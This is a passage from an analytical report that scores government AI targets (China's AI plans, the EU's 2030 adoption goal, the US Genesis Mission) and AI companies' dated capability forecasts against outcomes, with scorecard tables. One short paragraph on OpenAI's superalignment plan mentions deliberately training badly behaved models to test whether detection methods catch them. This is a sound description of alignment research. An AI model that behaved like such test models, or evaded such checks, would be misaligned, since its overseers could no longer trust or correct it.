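The plan probably influenced where money went more than the total amount. If the official totals are right, companies passed each target years early, so such low targets can hardly have driven their growth. If the narrower estimates are right, the industry grew at roughly the planned speed at first and then fell behind, which is no better evidence that the plan raised growth. The plan's effect is also hard to isolate because there is no China without it for comparison, and national pledges, local subsidies and a worldwide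 AI boom all arrived together.

### The AI Plus targets

In August 2025 the State Council issued new targets, called "AI Plus", for six areas ranging from scientific research to public administration. The use of new-generation smart devices, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) and similar applications should exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

The 70% figure is hard to assess because the State Council did not specify whether it refers to people, companies or devices sold. Manufacturers shipped more than 100 million smart devices, including AI phones and computers, in the first half of 2026, according to Xinhua. At that pace they would ship about 400 million in 2026 and 2027 together, enough to reach less than 30% of China's population even if every device went to a different person. But as a share of new phones, the figure could pass 70% simply because phone makers put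 AI chips into most of their models.

The figure officials quote most often is the share of manufacturers using AI. According to Li, more than 30% of those with a turnover of at least 20 million yuan were using it by the end of 2025. In December 2026 Wei again gave the share among major manufacturers as more than 30%. The share may have grown somewhat between the two statements, but there is no sign of the doubling needed to reach 70% by the end of 2027. The figure also excludes small companies, and neither official explained how much a factory must use AI to be counted. An earlier figure, that 15% of Chinese companies had adopted generative AI in 2023, covers a different technology and group of companies, so the two do not show a trend.

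Singer thinks the 2030 target will not be met. Mobile payments and food delivery already worked when China adopted them widely in the 2010s, and companies needed money mainly to find customers. But AI needs further development for each use, so a hospital would need months or years to adapt a system to its procedures and regulations. Venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly 50% in early 2025, and the second-quarter total of $4.7 billion was the lowest in a decade. Singer doubts that indebted local governments can fill the gap.

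iResearch's account of 2024 partly supports this. It found that large models did not fully meet customers' needs, that projects were expensive and often still experimental, and that some regions had idle computing centres. On the other hand, start-up funding leaves out what large technology companies spend from their own profits, and CAICT's total grew by 40% in the year that Singer was writing about. Singer also warns American officials not to underestimate China, which surprised them in 5G and industrial robots.

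Phone sales could raise the official percentage above 90% while most hospitals and factories still use AI for very little. That would meet the State Council's target and also fit Singer's prediction about the economy.

### Scorecard

The slippage ratios are measured from 20 July 2017. The official rows use 2023 as the date when the core AI industry passed 400 billion yuan, because CAICT's growth rates imply that it did so by then at the latest. Where the official and independent counts disagree, each has its own row. The AI Plus rows measure adoption by the share of manufacturers using AI, because it is the only adoption rate that officials have updated since the targets were published. The State Council may have meant a different measure.

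| Source | Threshold | Due date | Outcome | Delay | Slippage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State Council, 2017 | Core industry over 150 billion yuan, CAICT's count | 31 Dec 2020 | Met on time, by 2019 | At least 1 year early | At most 0.71 |
| Same | Same, iResearch's count | 31 Dec 2020 | Met on time, 2020 | None | At most 1.0 |
| Same | Core industry over 400 billion yuan, CAICT's count | 31 Dec 2025 | Met on time, by 2023 | At least 2 years early | At most 0.76 |
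| Same | Same, iResearch's count | 31 Dec 2025 | Probably missed; 269.7 billion in 2024 | – | – |
| Same | Core industry over 1 trillion yuan, CAICT's count | 31 Dec 2030 | Met on time, 2025 | 5 years early | 0.63 |
| Same | Related industries over 1 trillion yuan, iResearch's count | 31 Dec 2020 | Missed; 568.7 billion | – | – |
| Same | Related industries over 5 trillion yuan | 31 Dec 2025 | Unscorable; no official total | – | – |
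| Same | Technology in step with advanced levels | 31 Dec 2020 | Unscorable; no measure | – | – |
| Same | Some technologies and applications world-leading | 31 Dec 2025 | Met on time; already true in 2017 by the planners' account | – | – |
| Same | Major breakthroughs in basic theory | 31 Dec 2025 | Unscorable; no measure | – | – |
| Same | Initial AI laws, regulations and norms | 31 Dec 2025 | Met on time, by 2023 | At least 2 years early | At most 0.76 |
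| Same | World's main centre of AI innovation | 31 Dec 2030 | Not yet due; no measure | – | – |
| State Council, 2025 | 70% adoption | 31 Dec 2027 | Not yet due; over 30% of larger manufacturers | – | – |
| Same | 90% adoption | 31 Dec 2030 | Not yet due; over 30% of larger manufacturers | – | – |

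## The EU's 2030 adoption target and the US Genesis Mission

Like China's State Council, the European Union has a target for companies' use of AI. It wants 75% of EU enterprises to use cloud computing, big data or AI by 2030. An official survey tracks AI use, so this target is easier to score than the Chinese ones.

The Genesis Mission is a US programme to speed up science with AI. When President Trump launched it on 24 November 2025, he set deadlines of 60 days to one year for tasks such as listing research problems and demonstrating a computing platform. The same day, the Department of Energy (DOE), which leads the programme, announced that it would double the productivity of American science within a decade.

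### How far the EU is from 75%

The target is part of the Digital Decade, a set of goals that the EU adopted in 2022. Under its legal wording, a firm counts if it uses at least one of the three technologies, but commentators often apply the 75% to AI alone. The World Economic Forum (2024) did so when it wrote that AI uptake fell far short of the target.

On the lenient reading, the EU may already be fairly close to its target. In June 2026 the European Commission (2026) reported that 46.7% of firms used cloud computing, 39.9% data analytics and nearly 20% AI. These groups overlap, so we can be certain only that 46.7% or more use at least one of the three. If firms chose each technology independently, the share would be about 74% (1 − 0.533 × 0.601 × 0.80). But firms that use AI are more likely than others to use the cloud, so the true share is probably lower.

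Adoption of AI alone is much further behind the target. The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025) reports figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, which cover firms with 10 or more employees.

| Year | Share of firms using AI | Users for every 100 non-users |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 7.7% | 8 |
| 2023 | 8.1% | 9 |
| 2024 | 13.5% | 16 |
| 2025 | 20.0% | 25 |
| 2030, if the target covers AI alone | 75% | 300 |

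The Commission's projection was far too low. In July 2024 the World Economic Forum, summarising the Commission's annual progress report, wrote that only 17% of firms would be using AI by 2030 at current rates. The share passed 17% in 2025. The projection implied growth in the share of about 11% a year after 2023, but the share grew by 67% in 2024 and 48% in 2025.

### What growth the target now requires

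To get from 20% to 75% in five years, the share has to rise by 11 percentage points a year, and the largest annual rise so far is 6.5 points. In relative terms, it has to grow by only 30% a year, well below the 48% of 2025. The target looks out of reach in points but easy in percentages, so neither measure is a good guide to whether it will be met.

New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few non-users remain. In a simple model of this, the number of users per 100 non-users grows by the same percentage every year. To reach 75% adoption by 2030, that number has to rise from 25 to 300, which is 64% a year. It rose by 77% in 2024 and 60% in 2025.

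| Assumption | Share in 2030 | Year the share passes 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5 more points every year, as in 2025 | 52.5% | 2034 |
| S-curve at the 2025 rate | 72.5% | 2031 |
| S-curve at the average rate of 2024 and 2025 | 77% | 2030 |
| 48% growth every year, as in 2025 | Over 100%, which is impossible | 2029 |

The S-curve puts the EU within a few points of the target, but it assumes that every firm will eventually use AI. If only 80% ever do, the same calculation at the 2025 rate gives about 64% in 2030. Cloud computing gives reason for caution, because fewer than half of EU firms use it even though it has been on sale since the 2000s. The EU therefore looks more likely to narrowly miss the target on AI alone than to meet it. If it is on course, Eurostat's next figure should show about 29% of firms using AI in 2026.

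The threshold is also low, because the figure on the EU's data portal, data.europa.eu, is the share of firms that use at least one AI technology. A company with one transcription tool counts as much as one that has rebuilt its production around AI. Other definitions give very different results. EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) reports more than double Eurostat's share, but its figure covers small and mid-sized companies and refers to "AI and AM", a broader category than the headline suggests. Progress also varies between countries. In Bulgaria, 8.55% of firms used AI in 2025, about the same share as in the EU two years earlier.

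The EU may change the target before 2030. According to *Europe's digital decade* (Agence Europe, 2025), the European Commission was reconsidering some of its digital ambitions and had scheduled a revision of the programme for 2026. In June 2026 the Commission was still using the 2030 targets and thought faster action was needed to reach them. If it drops or rewrites the 75% target, the grade becomes "replaced".

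### The Genesis Mission's first year

The Trump administration's executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), compared the effort to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The mission's main product is to be the American Science and Security Platform, a single system through which researchers can use supercomputers, federal datasets, AI models and robotic laboratories. *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2025) pointed out that a president can assign tasks by executive order but cannot supply new money or legal powers.

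The Energy Secretary had 60 days, until 23 January 2026, to send the president's science adviser a list of at least 20 research challenges. DOE published 26 on 12 February (Zhang, 2026, *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission*). That was 20 days after the deadline, but the Secretary only had to submit the list by then, not publish it, and may have submitted it earlier.

The adviser then had 30 days to draw up a longer list with other agencies. In early July the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, still counted 26 challenges and wrote that others linked to agencies such as NASA were under consideration (*Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*). The list reached 33 by 24 November. Unless the adviser had an unpublished list, this step was four to nine months late.

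Three of the other tasks are hard to check because the order did not require officials to publish the results. By 22 February they had to identify the computing resources available to the mission, by 24 March the first datasets and AI models, and by 22 July the laboratories where AI could direct experiments. Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary who runs the programme, said in February that teams were on track (FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* (2026)).

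A plan for adding outside datasets securely was also due on 24 March. According to slides by the Department of Energy (2026), a group of experts was still working on a "cybersecurity and user vetting plan" on 27 March. If this was the same plan, the department missed the deadline by at least three days.

### The working platform due in August

The most important deadline was 21 August 2026, 270 days after the order. By then the Secretary had to "seek to demonstrate" an initial working version of the platform on at least one of the challenges, if there was enough money. The Secretary could meet this requirement by trying, even if the demonstration failed.

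DOE has two candidates for this demonstration. In June its nuclear weapons agency, the NNSA (2026), announced Aires Tide, a test vehicle that it had dropped twice from 32,000 feet in May. The agency called it the "first tangible demonstration of the platform" and said it was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster to develop than with traditional manufacturing, but did not explain how it calculated those figures. The designers used 3D printing and two supercomputers that were running before the order, so it is unclear how much the new platform contributed.

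On 22 July, DOE presented the platform at a summit in Washington. According to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026), the audience saw a pre-recorded video after several delays, and some were disappointed that it was not live. The video showed researchers choosing an AI model and starting work without a separate purchase. A manager at Oak Ridge National Laboratory said her team had concentrated on letting users from different institutions log in with a single account. The 278 research teams that won grants were to get access later, and the director of another laboratory spoke of using the platform "as it emerges".

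The department therefore met the deadline a month early if a demonstration by its own staff is enough. All the judges were officials or laboratory managers with a stake in the programme. A stricter test would be whether outside researchers had used the platform to make progress on one of the challenges by August, which the demonstration did not show.

The Secretary also had to report to the president within a year, including on "measurable scientific advances". On 24 November 2026 the Department of Energy (DOE) instead published a fact sheet for the public, *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). Its headline figures are 297 research projects at 369 institutions, $2.5 billion in computing and AI tools from companies, and a new supercomputer called Lux. These are mostly resources for researchers, and they show that DOE has organised a great deal in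 a year but not how much science has come out of it.

### Doubling American science in a decade

The ten-year goal of doubling productivity comes from a Department of Energy (DOE) press release, *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), not from the order itself. The nearest phrase in the order is a promise to "multiply the return on taxpayer investment into research and development". DOE announced the goal on the day Trump signed the order, although *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) described it as a later addition.

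Officials have described the goal in different ways. In the press release, it was to double the "productivity and impact" of American science and engineering. In June 2026 Gil applied it to the country's "trillion dollar-a-year R&D engine", which includes research by private companies (Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026)). The following month he wrote only of research productivity, not impact.

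Doubling productivity in ten years requires growth of about 7.2% a year. If productivity means results per dollar, results must grow faster than spending. If spending grew by 3% a year, for example, American researchers would need to produce 2.7 times as much in 2035 as in 2025. There is no agreed way to count results, however.

DOE discussed this problem with more than 400 people from universities and charities in February 2026. According to the department's *Summaries of Participant Breakout Sessions* (2026), the participants largely agreed that counts of papers and citations were poor measures, and they worried that AI would produce a flood of low-quality papers. They preferred to measure impact, such as new capabilities or technology that people use, but estimated that a discovery currently takes about 20 years to have an impact. Unless AI greatly shortens that delay, most of the impact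 of the programme's research will come after the 2035 deadline.

Some individual challenges have clearer thresholds. IFP lists a goal of building nuclear reactors at least twice as fast and cutting their operating costs by more than 50%, and another of improving the cost and reliability of electricity by at least 10%. It recommends that DOE choose fewer challenges, set measurable outcomes and report progress to Congress. If these goals had dates, they would show much earlier whether the programme is working.

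Funding is also uncertain. Both chambers of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for a new DOE office for AI and quantum computing, and a Senate draft from November allows about $468 million for Genesis work. Gil told Wilkinson that the programme could not succeed on the planned scale unless Congress adopted it as its own. That may well be true, but it would also give officials a ready explanation if the programme missed its targets, as the funding condition did for Markram. Zhang (2026) reports in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Gil also disputed claims that his office was diverting other research money to Genesis.

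### Administrative deadlines and capability forecasts

An administrative deadline is a date by which officials must do something mostly within their own power, such as publishing a list or opening a website. If they run late, they can usually publish a shorter list or open a simpler site. A capability forecast is a prediction of what a technology will be able to do, so its success depends on discoveries that nobody can make on demand. Doubling scientific output is a forecast of this kind, though DOE worded it as an aim.

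Meeting early administrative deadlines is weak evidence that a programme will reach its later scientific goal, because good administrators can meet deadlines even when the goal is impossible. The Human Brain Project released its six platforms half a year early in 2016, but it had dropped the goal of emulating the brain by 2020.

Suppose that a programme like Genesis has a 20% chance of reaching its ten-year goal, and that 90% of programmes that eventually succeed meet their first-year deadlines, as do 80% of those that fail. Learning that a programme has met its deadlines then raises its chance only from 20% to 22%. Learning that it has missed them lowers the chance to 11%, because a programme that cannot publish a list on time may have deeper problems. These percentages are invented, but meeting early deadlines is weak evidence of success whenever successful and unsuccessful programmes both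 usually meet them.

The EU's 2030 target depends partly on governments, which can subsidise AI and train people to use it, and partly on companies, which decide whether to adopt it. Progress towards the target is better evidence than the Genesis deadlines, because the target is for something Eurostat measures every year.

### Scorecard

The ratios for the Genesis deadlines use 24 November 2025 as the start date. The date for the longer list of challenges assumes that the Secretary submitted the original list on time.

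| Source | Threshold | Due date | Outcome | Delay | Slippage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Decade, 2022 | 75% of firms use cloud, big data or AI | 31 Dec 2030 | Not yet due; at least 46.7% | – | – |
| Same | 75% of firms use AI | 31 Dec 2030 | Not yet due; 20.0% in 2025 | – | – |
| World Economic Forum, on the Commission's 2024 projection | 17% of firms use AI | 31 Dec 2030 | Met on time, 2025 | 5 years early | About 0.2 |
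| Trump administration | At least 20 challenges, sent to the science adviser | 23 Jan 2026 | Met on time or late, by 12 Feb | Up to 20 days | Up to 1.3 |
| Same | Longer list with other agencies | 22 Feb 2026 | Met late, between July and Nov | 4 to 9 months | 2.4 to 4.1 |
| Same | Computing resources identified | 22 Feb 2026 | Unscorable; no duty to publish | – | – |
| Same | First datasets and models identified | 24 March 2026 | Unscorable; no duty to publish | – | – |
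| Same | Plan for adding outside datasets securely | 24 March 2026 | Probably late; apparently unfinished on 27 March | At least 3 days | At least 1.0 |
| Same | Review of robotic laboratories | 22 July 2026 | Unscorable; no duty to publish | – | – |
| Same | First working platform, shown by DOE | 21 Aug 2026 | Met on time, 22 July | 1 month early | 0.9 |
| Same | First working platform, in use by outside researchers on a challenge | 21 Aug 2026 | Unscorable; no independent test | – | – |
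| Same | Report to the president | 24 Nov 2026 | Unscorable; no duty to publish | – | – |
| Department of Energy, 2025 | Productivity and impact of US science doubled | 24 Nov 2035 | Not yet due; no agreed measure | – | – |

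## Dated forecasts from AI companies

AI companies also forecast capabilities, usually for dates months or a few years away. Several forecasts by two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, have already passed their target dates. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an AI "research intern" on schedule, judged by a test it had chosen itself. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, forecast in March 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within six months. This happened inside Anthropic about a year late, and there is no sign yet that it has happened for software in general.

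### OpenAI's four-year plan for alignment

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to align superintelligence, that is, to get AI much smarter than people to do what people intend. The team's goal, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), was to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years".

The team planned to build an AI researcher about as capable as a human one, then run it on a very large scale to do much of the remaining work. The plan required three kinds of research. People would use AI systems to help them judge work too difficult to check alone. Software would search the AI for bad behaviour and for problems in its internal workings. The researchers would also deliberately train badly behaved models to see whether their methods caught them.

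OpenAI called the goal "incredibly ambitious" and did not guarantee success, so it was a target rather than a forecast. Unusually, it also set a threshold for counting the problem as solved, which was evidence that convinced the machine learning and safety community. This leaves open how many experts must agree, but it is clearer than most of the thresholds in government plans.

OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted about ten months. In May 2024 its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, which dissolved the team and moved its members to other groups. Leike complained publicly that the team had been struggling to get computing power. In 2023 OpenAI had promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. This was a fixed amount, so it became a smaller share of the total as OpenAI bought more. The company has not published how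 much of it the team received.

OpenAI's deadline for the goal is 5 July 2027, seven months away. The goal may count as replaced, because the team pursuing it no longer exists, although OpenAI had expected many teams to contribute and still does alignment research. Either way, the goal looks out of reach by the deadline. In September 2026 the company wrote that it did not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.

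### The AI research intern

In a livestream on 28 October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set new dates for automated research. They aimed for an AI research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* reported. The Information described the dates as a "very specific prediction" by Pachocki. Altman wrote at the time that the company might totally fail, so the dates are best read as targets that OpenAI's leaders thought they could hit.

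On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built the automated research intern it had set as a goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, made the measurements and published the assessment itself.

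Much of OpenAI's evidence concerns how heavily its researchers use AI agents. By mid-August they were running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the 3.1 figure measures how much work researchers hand over, not how many of them the agents could replace. The figure also includes time agents spend on tasks they fail.

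OpenAI grouped tasks by how long a person would need for them and found that agents generally succeeded more often in July than in January. But in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group, a person had to step in at least once. OpenAI's definition allows human direction, so these interventions do not disqualify the system, but they do mean that OpenAI gave little direct evidence about tasks lasting several days, the hardest part of the definition.

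OpenAI met the goal on time by its own measure, and there is some outside support for its claim. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, or two working days, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. If a competitor's model could do that in the spring, OpenAI's claim for September is plausible.

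The 2028 goal is much harder. People still set OpenAI's research priorities, choose which results to pursue and decide which systems to release, and agents do very little high-level planning. An automated researcher would presumably have to take over much of that work.

### Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code

At the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said on 10 March 2025 that he thought a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" was three to six months away. He said AI might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). The latest dates for these forecasts were 10 September 2025 and 10 March 2026, respectively.

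He did not say whose code he meant. He was talking about programming as an occupation, and Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, took him to mean all code. But he often sees the technology first in his own company, so a lenient reader could limit the forecast to Anthropic's code.

| Date | Whose code | Share that AI wrote | Where the figure comes from |
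|---|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | Anthropic | Low single digits | Figures quoted by a technology website |
| October 2025 | Anthropic | Below 90% | A sceptical outside researcher's judgement |
| January 2026 | Anthropic | "Pretty much 100%" | An employee's estimate |
| January 2026 | Most other businesses | About 20% to 40% | Press report |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Over 80% | Company measurement |
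| September 2026 | Anthropic | Over 90% | Share-sale documents |

Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (October 2025) concluded that the forecast had probably not come true, even when charitably limited to Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), Boris Cherny, who works on Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, wrote in January 2026 that AI wrote all his own code and nearly all of the company's. Anthropic's measured figure four months later was lower. The website The State of AI describes it as the share of code merged into the company's main codebase that Claude had written. Cherny may have been counting differently, or generalising from his own team.

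The September figure is the strongest because it comes from Anthropic's filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission for its public share sale, beginning with *Form S-1* (2026) on 26 October, and investors can sue a company over false statements in such filings. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reported the figure the next day, and 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026) adds that each engineer's daily code output in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average.

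Given that second number, an engineer who typed as much code as in 2024 would now account for only about 2% of the total. AI can therefore write 90% of a company's code without people writing any less, because it writes so much more. Nobody knows how much of the additional code the company would have paid people to write.

For Anthropic, the forecast came true 9 to 13 months late, between June and September 2026. For all software, it failed by a wide margin. In January, Fortune (2026) reported shares of about 20% to 40% in most other businesses. These will have risen since, but no comparable measurement exists for late 2026. The gap probably has more to do with adoption than with what AI can do. Anthropic's engineers had immediate access to the newest models and strong reasons to use them, while other businesses had to buy the tools, check their security and change how people worked.

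Amodei also predicted at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that AI might do most or all of the work of software engineers in six to twelve months, or by January 2027 at the latest.

### Very powerful AI by early 2027

In March 2025, the same month as Amodei's talk, Anthropic made its most ambitious forecast, telling the White House science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Such AI would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields, use a computer in all the ways an office worker can, and work on its own for days or weeks.

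A few days later, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that he was 70 or 80 percent confident that models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields would arrive in "another two years, three years, maybe four years". That extends the deadline to March 2029, up to two years later than the date in the policy document.

Neither version is due yet. The best measure of progress is an index in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), which rates research tasks on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its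 AI R&D work*, 2026; IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). AI did none of the measured work with full autonomy.

To build the index, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. Claude is not an independent judge of its own contribution, so bias may inflate the 26%. The bias is less likely to explain the six-month rise from under 1%, unless the rating method also changed.

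Early 2027 is close, and Claude is still far from replacing a whole research staff. Anthropic will probably miss that date if its forecast is read strictly, because an AI that matched top scientists in most fields should be able to do at least some research without supervision. Amodei's range of two to four years looks much more realistic.

### Elon Musk's moving dates

Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has several times forecast when AI will be smarter than people. In July 2020 he told The New York Times that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. In an interview streamed on his social network X in April 2024, he said he expected AI to be smarter than the smartest human "probably next year", and within two years at the latest. In Davos in January 2026 he said this might happen by the end of that year, and no later than 2027.

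Musk did not propose a test for being smarter than a person, and AI already beats every human at some tasks. Even so, his first two forecasts are best graded as missed, because by setting a new date in 2026 he implied that they had not come true.

Musk's deadline moved back by about one and a half to two and a half years in the five and a half years between his first forecast and his latest, so it has drawn closer. If it keeps moving back by less than a year each year, he will eventually be right. An anonymous blog post, Intelligibberish's *The Prediction Reckoning* (2026), complains that Musk faces no consequences for moving the date.

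### Forecasts that progress beat

Outsiders have often underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict AI scores on MATH, a set of school competition problems. They expected about 13% by June 2022 and about 50% in 2025. A Google model reached 50% in June 2022, three years early.

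AI also did better than forecasters expected at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, experienced forecasters gave AI about a 2% chance of winning a gold medal by 2025, and specialists gave it about 9%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. The contest's coordinators marked DeepMind's answers.

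FrontierMath, a set of research-level math problems, came out in November 2024, and the best models solved under 2% of them. The mathematician Terence Tao expected the hardest ones he had seen to remain beyond AI for at least several years. A month later, OpenAI reported that its o3 model had scored 25%. The result was less surprising than it appeared, because the set included many easier problems and OpenAI had funded its creation. But by late 2026, AI systems were settling research questions that had been open for decades, so Tao's estimate was too long.

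Forecasts in general surveys have been both too high and too low. In a survey on AI progress in 2025, which the research institute Epoch AI helped to score, people expected AI to reach 88% by the end of the year on a standard test of repairing real software. The best result was 81%. They also underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by about half. The yearly State of AI Report gives a longer record. Of the 69 forecasts its writers made between 2018 and 2025, they count 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses, a 48% success rate.

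Claude Mythos Preview surprised forecasters in April 2026. On an index combining many tests, it scored about 8 points higher than the model Anthropic had released two months before, a rise that had previously taken about six months. In *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blogger at Forecasting AI Futures wrote that they had "completely failed to anticipate this", even though they had recently written about the pace of development.

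### How the writers of "AI 2027" graded themselves

The best-documented forecast from outside the AI companies is AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario that a small research group, the AI Futures Project, published in April 2025. The group's best-known member, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. In the scenario, AI takes over programming early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year.

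In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared AI 2027's predictions for 2025 with what had happened (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). They estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the forecast pace, and in July they raised the estimate to about 75%. On this scorecard, those are slippage ratios of about 1.5 and 1.3.

Their worst miss was on the software test. They forecast that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. Their revenue forecast for the leading company, $18 billion a year, was slightly low, as OpenAI reached about $20 billion. AI's ability to complete long programming tasks was on pace with their model but well behind a graph they had published, because, they reported, the graph was wrong.

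Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the predictions by category because nearly half of them concerned computing power. Averaging them one by one would have given a higher figure, 75%. They were marking their own work, but choosing the lower result makes the grade more believable.

The group has changed its dates repeatedly, as the table shows. An "automated coder" is good enough that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. A "superhuman AI researcher" meets a higher standard, where a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

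| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI takes over programming | Early 2027, in the scenario |
| February 2026 | AI takes over programming | 2029 (Kokotajlo); early 2030s (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Even odds before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 (all the update's writers) |

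The forecast dates moved later during 2025 and then earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for the automated coder from late 2029 to an earlier date. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened their forecasts only slightly and expressed somewhat more confidence in them. Less than three months later, they made their largest change.

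FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had reviewed the original models and expected slower progress because of research bottlenecks, commercial pressures and government intervention. Kokotajlo and his colleagues moved towards that view during 2025. FutureSearch's forecasters later conceded that many of the scenario's details had come "scarily close" to what happened.

### The November 2026 update

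A METR report prompted the November change. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic with access to internal data and staff. It estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had been gaining points on a combined set of tests 1.9 times as fast as before, according to 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026). METR guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80% of the speedup.

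A pace of 1.9 is 0.9 more than the old pace, and 80% of 0.9 is about 0.7, so the forecasters estimated that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Although these forecasters are best known for expecting fast progress, they had underestimated it. Even with Kokotajlo's aggressive settings, their August model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

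They then estimated in several ways when a superhuman researcher would arrive. Extending recent progress in a straight line gives July to September 2027. Extending Anthropic's automation index gives late 2027, and extending its staff's reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. Their full model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

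These estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because most of them rely on data from one company. METR itself called the 80% a guess. When it changed its assumptions about how hard the tests were, the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. With the same 80%, the part due to AI would range from about 1.1 to 2.5, and at the bottom of that range there would be little reason to change the August forecast. The 2027 date is therefore reasonable, but it depends heavily on uncertain assumptions. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects reactions from other observers. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, but many others remain sceptical.

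### How companies differ from public programmes

Company forecasts come due sooner than those of the brain and computing programmes, which mostly worked to dates ten years or more away. Amodei forecast that AI would write 90% of code within six months, and OpenAI gave itself 11 months to build its AI research intern. Short forecasts let readers learn quickly whether a company's dates can be trusted, but even a modest delay produces a large slippage ratio, such as the ratio of up to 3.1 for Amodei's forecast when applied to code at Anthropic.

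Company leaders also see models months before release, so their forecasts for the next half-year partly describe something that already exists. OpenAI was already tracking its progress towards the intern internally when Altman announced the goal, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028*. This early access helps them predict what a model will be able to do, but helps much less in predicting how fast other businesses will start using it, which is where Amodei's forecasts were furthest off.

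The same privacy makes outcomes hard to check. Anyone could count the processors in Japan's parallel computers or download the mouse brain map, but only OpenAI has the records behind its success rates. METR saw Anthropic's data but had to remove from its public report the evidence that growth in computing power did not explain the faster progress. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company and verify measurements like its automation index, which would let outsiders score its later forecasts with more confidence.

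Public programmes need to persuade a government, usually once every few years. AI companies raise money far more often and in larger amounts, and an early date for a powerful system gives people a reason to invest. OpenAI announced its research goals alongside plans for $1.4 trillion of computing, on the day it completed a restructuring that made it easier to raise capital. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing as a plan built around AI that improves itself, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its competitors without such AI.

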